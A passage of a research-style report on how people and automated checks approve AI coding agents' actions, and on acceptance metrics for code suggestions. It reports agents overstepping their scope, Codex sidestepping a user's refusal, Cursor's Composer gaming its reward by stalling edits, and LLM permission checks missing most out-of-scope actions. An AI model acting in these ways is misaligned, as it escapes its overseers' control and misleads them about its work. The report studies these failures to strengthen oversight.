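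Narrow rules are much safer. A rule that lets the agent run the shop's tests removes a prompt that nobody needs to read. But a "don't ask again" button tempts people to widen permissions while thinking about something else. Wang and colleagues point out that nothing in current products narrows them again. Salerno and colleagues warn against software that learns rules from past approvals, because people may have approved a long run of actions when they were tired or facing a deadline.

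*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is the best test of whether fewer prompts lead to better decisions. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day of emails and travel. Eleven actions were part of the assistant's job, while the other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond it. One group was asked about every action. A second was asked only about actions that an automated check didn't let through. A third began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

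| | Approve every action | Automated check first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved when a prompt appeared | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Cutting the prompts by almost half didn't make people stricter about the rest. The automated check had referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, so a person approved every one that went ahead in that group. The people with standing rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Perhaps having set the rules made them feel protected.

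Some of these approvals were hardly mistakes. For example, 88% of the people asked to approve each action let the assistant telephone the airport to confirm a flight. The comparison with standing rules is also less reliable than the other comparison, because Yan assigned later recruits only to the standing-rules group. With only 18 actions, people could not become as jaded as a programmer who has seen 500 prompts, so reducing the number of prompts may help more over a long working day than it did in this study.

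The 60% catch rate in Yan's study is far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's. Yan's participants read descriptions in everyday language, more than a third of the actions were unrequested, and the whole session had 18 prompts. Anthropic's testers read commands, one of which was dangerous. Nobody has varied these features separately with the same people, so we can't say which matters most.

This remedy leaves unchecked both the actions that no longer trigger a prompt and the person's judgement on those that do, however many prompts there are.

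### Prompts that state effects

A command can look the same whether it is safe or destructive. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which programmers run to delete old build files and rebuild a project. A separate file in the project determines what the command deletes, so even someone who reads the command carefully can't tell whether it will remove only the build folder or the source code and its history.

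Their system first runs the command in an isolated copy of the project with no network access and records what happens. It then gives an AI approver a short report, with entries such as a source file shrinking from 29 bytes to 11, and keeps the changes only if the approver agrees. They tested it on 102 tasks with harm hidden inside a tool, each paired with a harmless task that used the same command.

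| What the AI approver saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| These and the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The approver could tell the two kinds of task apart when it was shown the effects, but otherwise it could prevent harm only by being suspicious of everything.

Because the approver was a model, this shows that the information is sufficient for a good decision, not that a busy person would use it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues list the same benefit for human approvers as a hypothesis for future research. The hypothesis is promising because a statement of effects gives people evidence to check, as the path through the maze and the table of shipping results did. In the case of the shop's agent, people would find it much harder to approve "Deletes 14,212 orders, including 9,870 from paying customers"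 by reflex than a line of database code.

A statement of effects describes one trial run, and the program can behave differently the next time. The trial can't safely include actions that reach outside the isolated copy, such as sending an email, so the statement can't show their results. It also doesn't establish whether the person wanted the effects, and people who no longer read prompts won't read it.

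### Actions that people can undo

Catching a bad action in advance matters less if the action is easy to reverse. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that holds back all of an agent's changes until the user accepts them. It also shows the agent what each command did and lets it go back a step. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents detected and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the agent left the changes in place because they appeared consistent with the task, but the user could still reject them at the end.

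Relying on an agent to notice and reverse its own harmful changes is risky. When Wu, Chen and colleagues ran YoloFS on their own tasks, 35.3% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm, mostly because the agent never reversed the change.

Some actions can't be undone. Among the damage reports where the outcome was known, 40% involved files that the user couldn't fully recover. Better backups would have saved many of those files, but a backup can't undo a leaked password or a sent email. Zhong and colleagues therefore keep a prompt for access to sensitive files and let most other work proceed without one. Salerno and colleagues similarly suggest that ordinary prompts could show whether an action is reversible and ask for extra confirmation when it isn't.

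Undo also moves the person's review to the end, when there may be hundreds of changes to check. In the survey of 203 developers, 55% found large or multi-file changes difficult to review. An error the reviewer misses stays in the project, as the silent defects did in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

### Automated review in place of a person

Claude Code's automated check is a language model. Anthropic says that harmless actions, such as reading files or editing code inside the project, skip the check. For everything else, a quick first pass either allows the action or sends it to a slower second pass, which reasons about it before deciding. The check reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. If the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes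 back to asking the person for approval.

The check does less well on real mistakes than on planted ones. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 actions in which an agent had overstepped during employees' own work, and the check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses the company examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history.

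Independent tests produced worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) stress-tested the check in April with deliberately ambiguous requests. According to *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), most actions outside the permitted scope got approval, and many actions that changed something never reached the check.

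Yang and colleagues then ran three coding agents on the same 128 tasks, such as deleting old files from experiments, and recorded the results of each product's own check on the agent's actions. An action counted as out of scope if it affected something the task's answer key listed as off limits, such as a colleague's files. They later added a sentence stating the limits to each request and put the same actions through the checks again.

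| | Out-of-scope actions approved | Permitted actions blocked | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original request** | | | |
| Claude Code | 54% | 37% | 0.2 |
| Codex | 93% | 10% | −0.2 |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 31% | −0.3 |
| **Limits stated** | | | |
| Claude Code | 8% | 2% | 3.5 |
| Codex | 20–26% | 3% | 2.5–2.7 |
| Qwen Code | 20% | 2% | 2.9 |

(The $d'$ values come from the rates. Claude Code's agent proposed only 24 out-of-scope actions and Qwen Code's only 35, so the figures for those two are rough.)

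With the original requests, the checks couldn't tell permitted actions from forbidden ones at all. This is compatible with the 89% in Anthropic's study because the two tests involve different kinds of mistake. A command that wipes a disk is dangerous whoever asks for it, but deleting a colleague's files is wrong only because a limit forbids it. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the request nor anything the agent had looked up contained the relevant limit. Stronger models didn't usefully improve the checks. With a stronger model, Codex's check missed 82 of 84 actions, up from 77. Claude Code's check stopped nearly everything because the stronger model refused to give verdicts, which the product treats as blocks.

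Replacing the person with an automated reviewer removes the only party who knows the unstated limits. A developer would notice that an agent was about to act on a colleague's files if they read the prompt and it named the owner. No experiment has measured how often developers catch this kind of mistake. Comparing that rate with an automated reviewer's would tell us the most about what is lost by automating review.

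Handing difficult cases back to a person helps only if the person decides well, and Yan's participants approved nearly half of the unrequested actions that the check passed to them. A refusal can also be hard to enforce. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusal. An interface could let people refuse either a single command or the whole approach.

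For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves. Given the testers' results, an ordinary approval prompt is unlikely to produce that review. A prompt that appears rarely, states the action's effects and asks for a reason might produce it, but nobody has tested one on agents' commands.

For everyday work, people's knowledge may be more useful before the agent starts. When Yang and colleagues reran the tasks with the limits stated, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs, and Claude Code finished 94% of its tasks correctly, up from 25%. The stated limits were complete because they came from the answer key. A hurried programmer's list won't be, and any limit the programmer forgets remains unchecked. Still, the shop's programmer can type "delete only orders marked as tests, and only in the test database" in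 about ten seconds, and only has to do it once, while still thinking about the task.

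## Reading acceptance data after release

Once a coding assistant is in daily use, nobody knows which of its suggestions are wrong, but the software can record what programmers do with each one. Product teams use these records to judge new models and displays. The records are good evidence of whether programmers want the suggestions, but not of whether they catch errors.

In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, Gong, Liggett and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft define a typical set of measures. For the faulty line `return total > 50`, they would mean:

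- **Shown:** the line appeared on the screen.
- **Accepted:** the programmer pressed Tab.
- **Dismissed:** the programmer actively got rid of the line, for example by pressing Escape.
- **Ignored:** the programmer did neither and carried on working.
- **Retained characters:** how much of the accepted text the programmer had not undone after 30 seconds or five minutes.

Some products also track how long a suggestion stays on the screen. Even so, a programmer who ignored a suggestion may never have noticed it, or may have read it and judged it wrong. Some acceptances are probably accidents. When Microsoft surveyed some of its own heavy Copilot users, six of the 16 who commented complained about how suggestions behaved in the editor, including suggestions that took over the Tab or Enter key.

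### Acceptance rates with different denominators

Suppose the assistant shows programmers 1,000 suggestions in a week, and 300 of them disappear within three quarters of a second because the programmer keeps typing. The programmers accept 210, dismiss 30 and ignore 760. They later delete or largely rewrite 70 of the 210 they accepted.

| What the team counts | What it divides by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
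| Accepted (210) | All shown (1,000) | 21% |
| Accepted (210) | Shown for more than 750 milliseconds (700) | 30% |
| Accepted (210) | Accepted or dismissed (240) | 87.5% |
| Accepted and mostly kept (140) | All shown (1,000) | 14% |

All four rates describe the same week, so we can't compare two products without knowing how each company counts.

*Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* (Dunay, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta used the 750-millisecond rule for its internal coding assistant. After one speed improvement, the assistant showed 26% more suggestions and developers accepted 17% more, but the acceptance rate fell. Dividing by all suggestions shown gives a drop of about 7%. Meta reported a drop of only 1%, perhaps because many of the extra suggestions disappeared too quickly to count under the rule.

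Meta was also introducing suggestions several lines long. Developers accepted about 29% of them, much the same as for single-line suggestions. Multi-line suggestions made up only 16% of those shown but 42% of all accepted characters. We calculate that each accepted multi-line suggestion added about 3.8 times as much code as a single-line one, so developers had much more to check each time they pressed Tab to accept one.

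A stricter measure of acceptance excludes suggestions that people accept but then delete or substantially change. Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service*, studied a tool that writes code for Ansible, a language for automating IT work. Its 3,910 returning users accepted 65.9% of 62,099 suggestions. The researchers then counted a suggestion as accepted only if the user didn't delete it, changed less than half of it and kept its module name, which determines what the code does. This lowered the rate to 49.1%.

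Users had deleted 18% of the suggestions they accepted. They may have found the grey text hard to read and accepted suggestions to examine them. But the stricter measure also discards some good suggestions. In 346 of the 1,710 cases where people edited the module name, they had only replaced the full name with a shorter version.

Google measures how much accepted text developers keep. *Smart Paste* (Nguyen, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature that suggests changes to code a developer has just pasted. Developers accepted 45% of its suggestions, and about 58% of the characters it added were still in the file half an hour later, compared with 54% for ordinary code completion.

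Smart Paste's acceptance rate also rose for reasons unrelated to the model. At first, a suggestion disappeared as soon as the developer moved the cursor or scrolled away. Keeping it on screen for at least two seconds raised the rate by 30.4%. The rate rose further as developers got used to the feature and began accepting imperfect suggestions they could quickly fix by hand.

The acceptance rate also depends on who is using the product. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed about 66,000 suggestions shown to 113 developers at a technology company. They trained a small model to predict whether a developer would accept the next suggestion. The model used 12 inputs, none of which described the suggestion itself. On a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions, it was right 92% of the time. The most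 useful input was the version of the programming tool, followed by the share of suggestions the developer had recently accepted.

The accuracy may be lower at other companies, but the result suggests that people can misread a dashboard when the share of suggestions going to each group of programmers changes. Suppose half of the shop's suggestions go to programmers who accept 50% of them and half to programmers who accept 20%, for an overall rate of 35%. If the first group starts getting 70% of the suggestions, the overall rate rises to 41%, although nobody's habits have changed. Randomly assigning programmers to the old and new versions prevents this mistake.

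### What Copilot's display experiments changed

Copilot can show a suggestion in seven ways: grey text, old and new code side by side, an insertion within a line, an inserted block, a deletion, a replaced word or a replaced line. It chooses one by comparing the suggested code with the existing code. Gong and colleagues report how often people dismissed grey text and the other six renderings, before and after a major update.

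| | Grey text | Other renderings |
|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 2.4% | 6.9% |
| Updated system | 1.7% | 5.3% |

People dismissed the other renderings about three times as often as grey text. Grey text may be less intrusive, but it also presents different suggestions, since it adds code while several of the others change or remove existing code. The comparison can't separate these two explanations. A dismissal rate of 2% also doesn't mean that people approved of the other 98%, because they can ignore grey text by continuing to type.

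An experiment on repeated suggestions gives a clearer result. If a developer ignored a suggestion shown in grey text and moved the cursor, the same suggestion could reappear in a different rendering. The researchers randomly assigned some developers to a version that prevented this, using the same model for everyone. Dismissals per person fell by 22.4%, while accepted suggestions and retained characters didn't change significantly. A team that looked only at dismissals might have wrongly concluded that its model had improved.

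The researchers reported 12 measures for each of these experiments, which increases the risk of a false positive. If nothing had changed and the measures were independent, at least one would have a 46% chance of passing the usual 5% test. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a result needs a p-value below about 0.0042. The researchers applied this correction to the results for the system they released, and the table uses the same threshold for their other comparisons.

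| Comparison and measure | Change | p-value | Survives correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Repeats prevented, same model** | | | |
| Dismissed suggestions | −22.4% | Below 0.00005 | Yes |
| Ignored suggestions | −5.8% | 0.033 | No |
| Time to display | +4.3% | Below 0.00005 | Yes |
| **New model only** | | | |
| Dismissed suggestions | +12.2% | 0.049 | No |
| Characters retained after 30 seconds | −13.3% | 0.0005 | Yes |
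| **New model and new display** | | | |
| Dismissed suggestions | −10.1% | 0.045 | No |
| People who accepted on two or more days | +2.9% | 0.022 | No |
| Time to display | −11.0% | Below 0.00005 | Yes |

The team tested 24 versions of its models, but the 22.4% fall would remain statistically significant even after a correction for hundreds of comparisons. The released system's 10.1% fall in dismissals is much less certain.

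Another display feature increased acceptances without clearly adding lasting code. Copilot can show the start of a suggestion as soon as it arrives instead of waiting for the rest. Turning this off reduced accepted suggestions by 10.2% (p = 0.0002), but retained characters fell by only 1.3%, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

### Wrong code that people accept and keep

None of these measures can show a catch rate, because none identifies the flawed suggestions. The faulty shipping rule could still be in the file at the 30-second, five-minute and half-hour checks, and count as a success each time. Retention reflects only the errors that somebody notices by then. It also falls when a programmer deletes correct code because the plan has changed.

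Suppose three products each show 1,000 suggestions and people accept 300.

| | Flawed suggestions accepted | Correct suggestions accepted | Acceptance rate | Catch rate | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 10 of 100 | 290 of 900 | 30% | 90% | 0.8 |
| Product B | 30 of 100 | 270 of 900 | 30% | 70% | 0 |
| Product C | 30 of 200 | 270 of 800 | 30% | 85% | 0.6 |

Users of product B accept three times as many errors as users of A, because they accept flawed and correct suggestions equally often. Users of C are better at telling the two apart, but its model makes twice as many errors, so they still accept 30. If nobody notices the errors in the first half hour, retention could be the same for all three products.

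The catch rates also look flattering, even for B, because people leave most suggestions unaccepted for all sorts of reasons.

During Copilot's development, acceptance data missed errors in two versions of the model. Both versions met the team's targets on its benchmarks and in an online experiment, but further testing showed that they put code in the wrong place, duplicated code and made suggestions too often. In later experiments, models that passed more unit tests tended to do only slightly better on retained characters, and this pattern could be due to chance.

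Errors can be very hard to see in a suggestion that is nearly right. When Nguyen and colleagues tested Smart Paste on past examples, its suggestions often differed from what the developer had done, but those that differed still had a median similarity of about 95 out of 100 to the developer's version. Many of the differences may have been harmless, but a pasted function missing an equals sign would also score very high.

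### Training models on acceptance

If a company trains its model on what people accept, it can end up rewarding errors that people miss. GitHub has already had trouble with simpler targets. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, it originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It added retained characters and other measures as targets. When it later trained a model by rewarding useful completions, an early version wrote overlong ones with too many comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

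Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains its Tab model directly on users' decisions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for showing nothing. If $p$ is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$

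The model therefore learns to show suggestions that have more than a 25% chance of acceptance. If people accept 40% of correct suggestions, 10% of obviously wrong ones and 40% of convincingly wrong ones, the expected rewards are 0.15, −0.15 and 0.15. Training would then discourage obvious errors but reward convincing ones as much as correct code.

This kind of training can still improve accuracy when people accept correct code more often than wrong code, because correct code then earns a higher reward on average. But it does the least to reduce errors that people can't see, which are the most likely to reach customers.

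Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and accounts for suggestion length. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since $0.79 \times 1.28$ is about 1.01, people who used the editor as much as before would accept about as many suggestions, with fewer interruptions. That probably makes the product better to use. But Jackson and colleagues don't report how many accepted suggestions were wrong, or whether the remaining errors became harder to spot.

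The rule for recording a rejection also affects what the model learns. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of this training in which a suggestion counts as not accepted unless the user presses Tab within ten seconds. A programmer who accepts the shipping rule after checking it for 15 seconds would be recorded as rejecting it. This time limit favours suggestions that people accept quickly, either because they are easy to check or because nobody checks them.

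Cursor has since used similar training for Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that after an update the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.3% more often and dissatisfied replies from users fell by 3.1%. But at one point the agent learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. The team noticed that the agent was editing less and changed the reward.

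The Composer team argues that real users expose attempts to exploit the reward that could go undetected on a benchmark, which helps the company fix the reward. This makes sense for failures that users notice. But most of Composer's feedback arrives within an hour, while the shop may not hear about its shipping error for weeks.

### Linking accepted suggestions to later defects

To learn about errors that people miss, a team could trace accepted suggestions to later bugs and audit a random sample. This routine is a proposal, not an established method.

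The assistant would give each suggestion an identifier and store the suggested code, the model and display versions, the rendering, the time on screen and the programmer's response. It would also store the code the programmer finally saved, so that the team could see whether the programmer had accepted a flawed line and then fixed it.

When somebody later fixes a bug, the project's version history shows which lines they changed and when those lines first appeared. If the fix turns `total > 50` into `total >= 50`, the team can trace the line back to the suggestion and record an error the programmer missed. The team could then report the number of these errors per 1,000 accepted suggestions after 90 days. Someone would have to check that each traced line caused the bug, because a fix often changes lines that weren't at fault.

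Comparing these defects with those in code that people typed themselves could be misleading, since people may use the assistant for easier work. Randomly assigning programmers to two displays and comparing their defect rates is better. Using the same formula as for a planted-error trial, detecting a fall from five defects per 1,000 accepted suggestions to four requires about 70,000 accepted suggestions per group, and more if some programmers are much more careful than others. A large product can collect that many, but the shop probably can't.

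Bug records contain only the errors that somebody found, so the team also needs an audit. Every month, reviewers could judge a random sample of suggestions without knowing which ones programmers had accepted. They should run the code on boundary cases, such as an order of exactly 50 dollars, because they could otherwise overlook the same convincing errors as the programmers. Planting a few errors in the sample would show how many the reviewers miss.

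The sample must include suggestions that people didn't accept, because a catch rate depends on those too. Let $a$ be the acceptance rate, $w_a$ the share of accepted suggestions that are wrong and $w_r$ the share of the others that are wrong. Then

$\text{catch rate} = \dfrac{(1-a)\,w_r}{a\,w_a + (1-a)\,w_r}$

Suppose people accept 30% of suggestions, and the audit finds errors in 3% of those and 15% of the rest. If a programmer accepts a flawed suggestion but fixes the flaw before saving, it counts as one of the rest. Out of every 1,000 suggestions, people accept nine flawed ones and avoid 105, so the catch rate is 92%. They also accept 291 of the 886 correct ones, or 33%, which gives a $d'$ of about 1.0. The team can compare these figures between displays, but it can't calculate them from acceptance data alone.

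If a team audits 400 accepted suggestions and finds 12 errors, the measured error rate is 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 1.7% to 5.2%. A monthly audit of this size would therefore reveal a serious problem but not a slight decline in quality. The team could pool several months of audits, or sample more heavily from code that handles payments and adjust the overall estimate for the oversampling.

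The audit also shows how many errors the bug records miss. If it finds 30 errors per 1,000 accepted suggestions and the records contain five, then only about one error in six has been recorded so far. A company that trains its model on acceptance could use the audited errors as negative examples, so that a mistake lowers the reward even when a user accepted it. It would then need a new sample, kept out of training, to test whether the model had improved.
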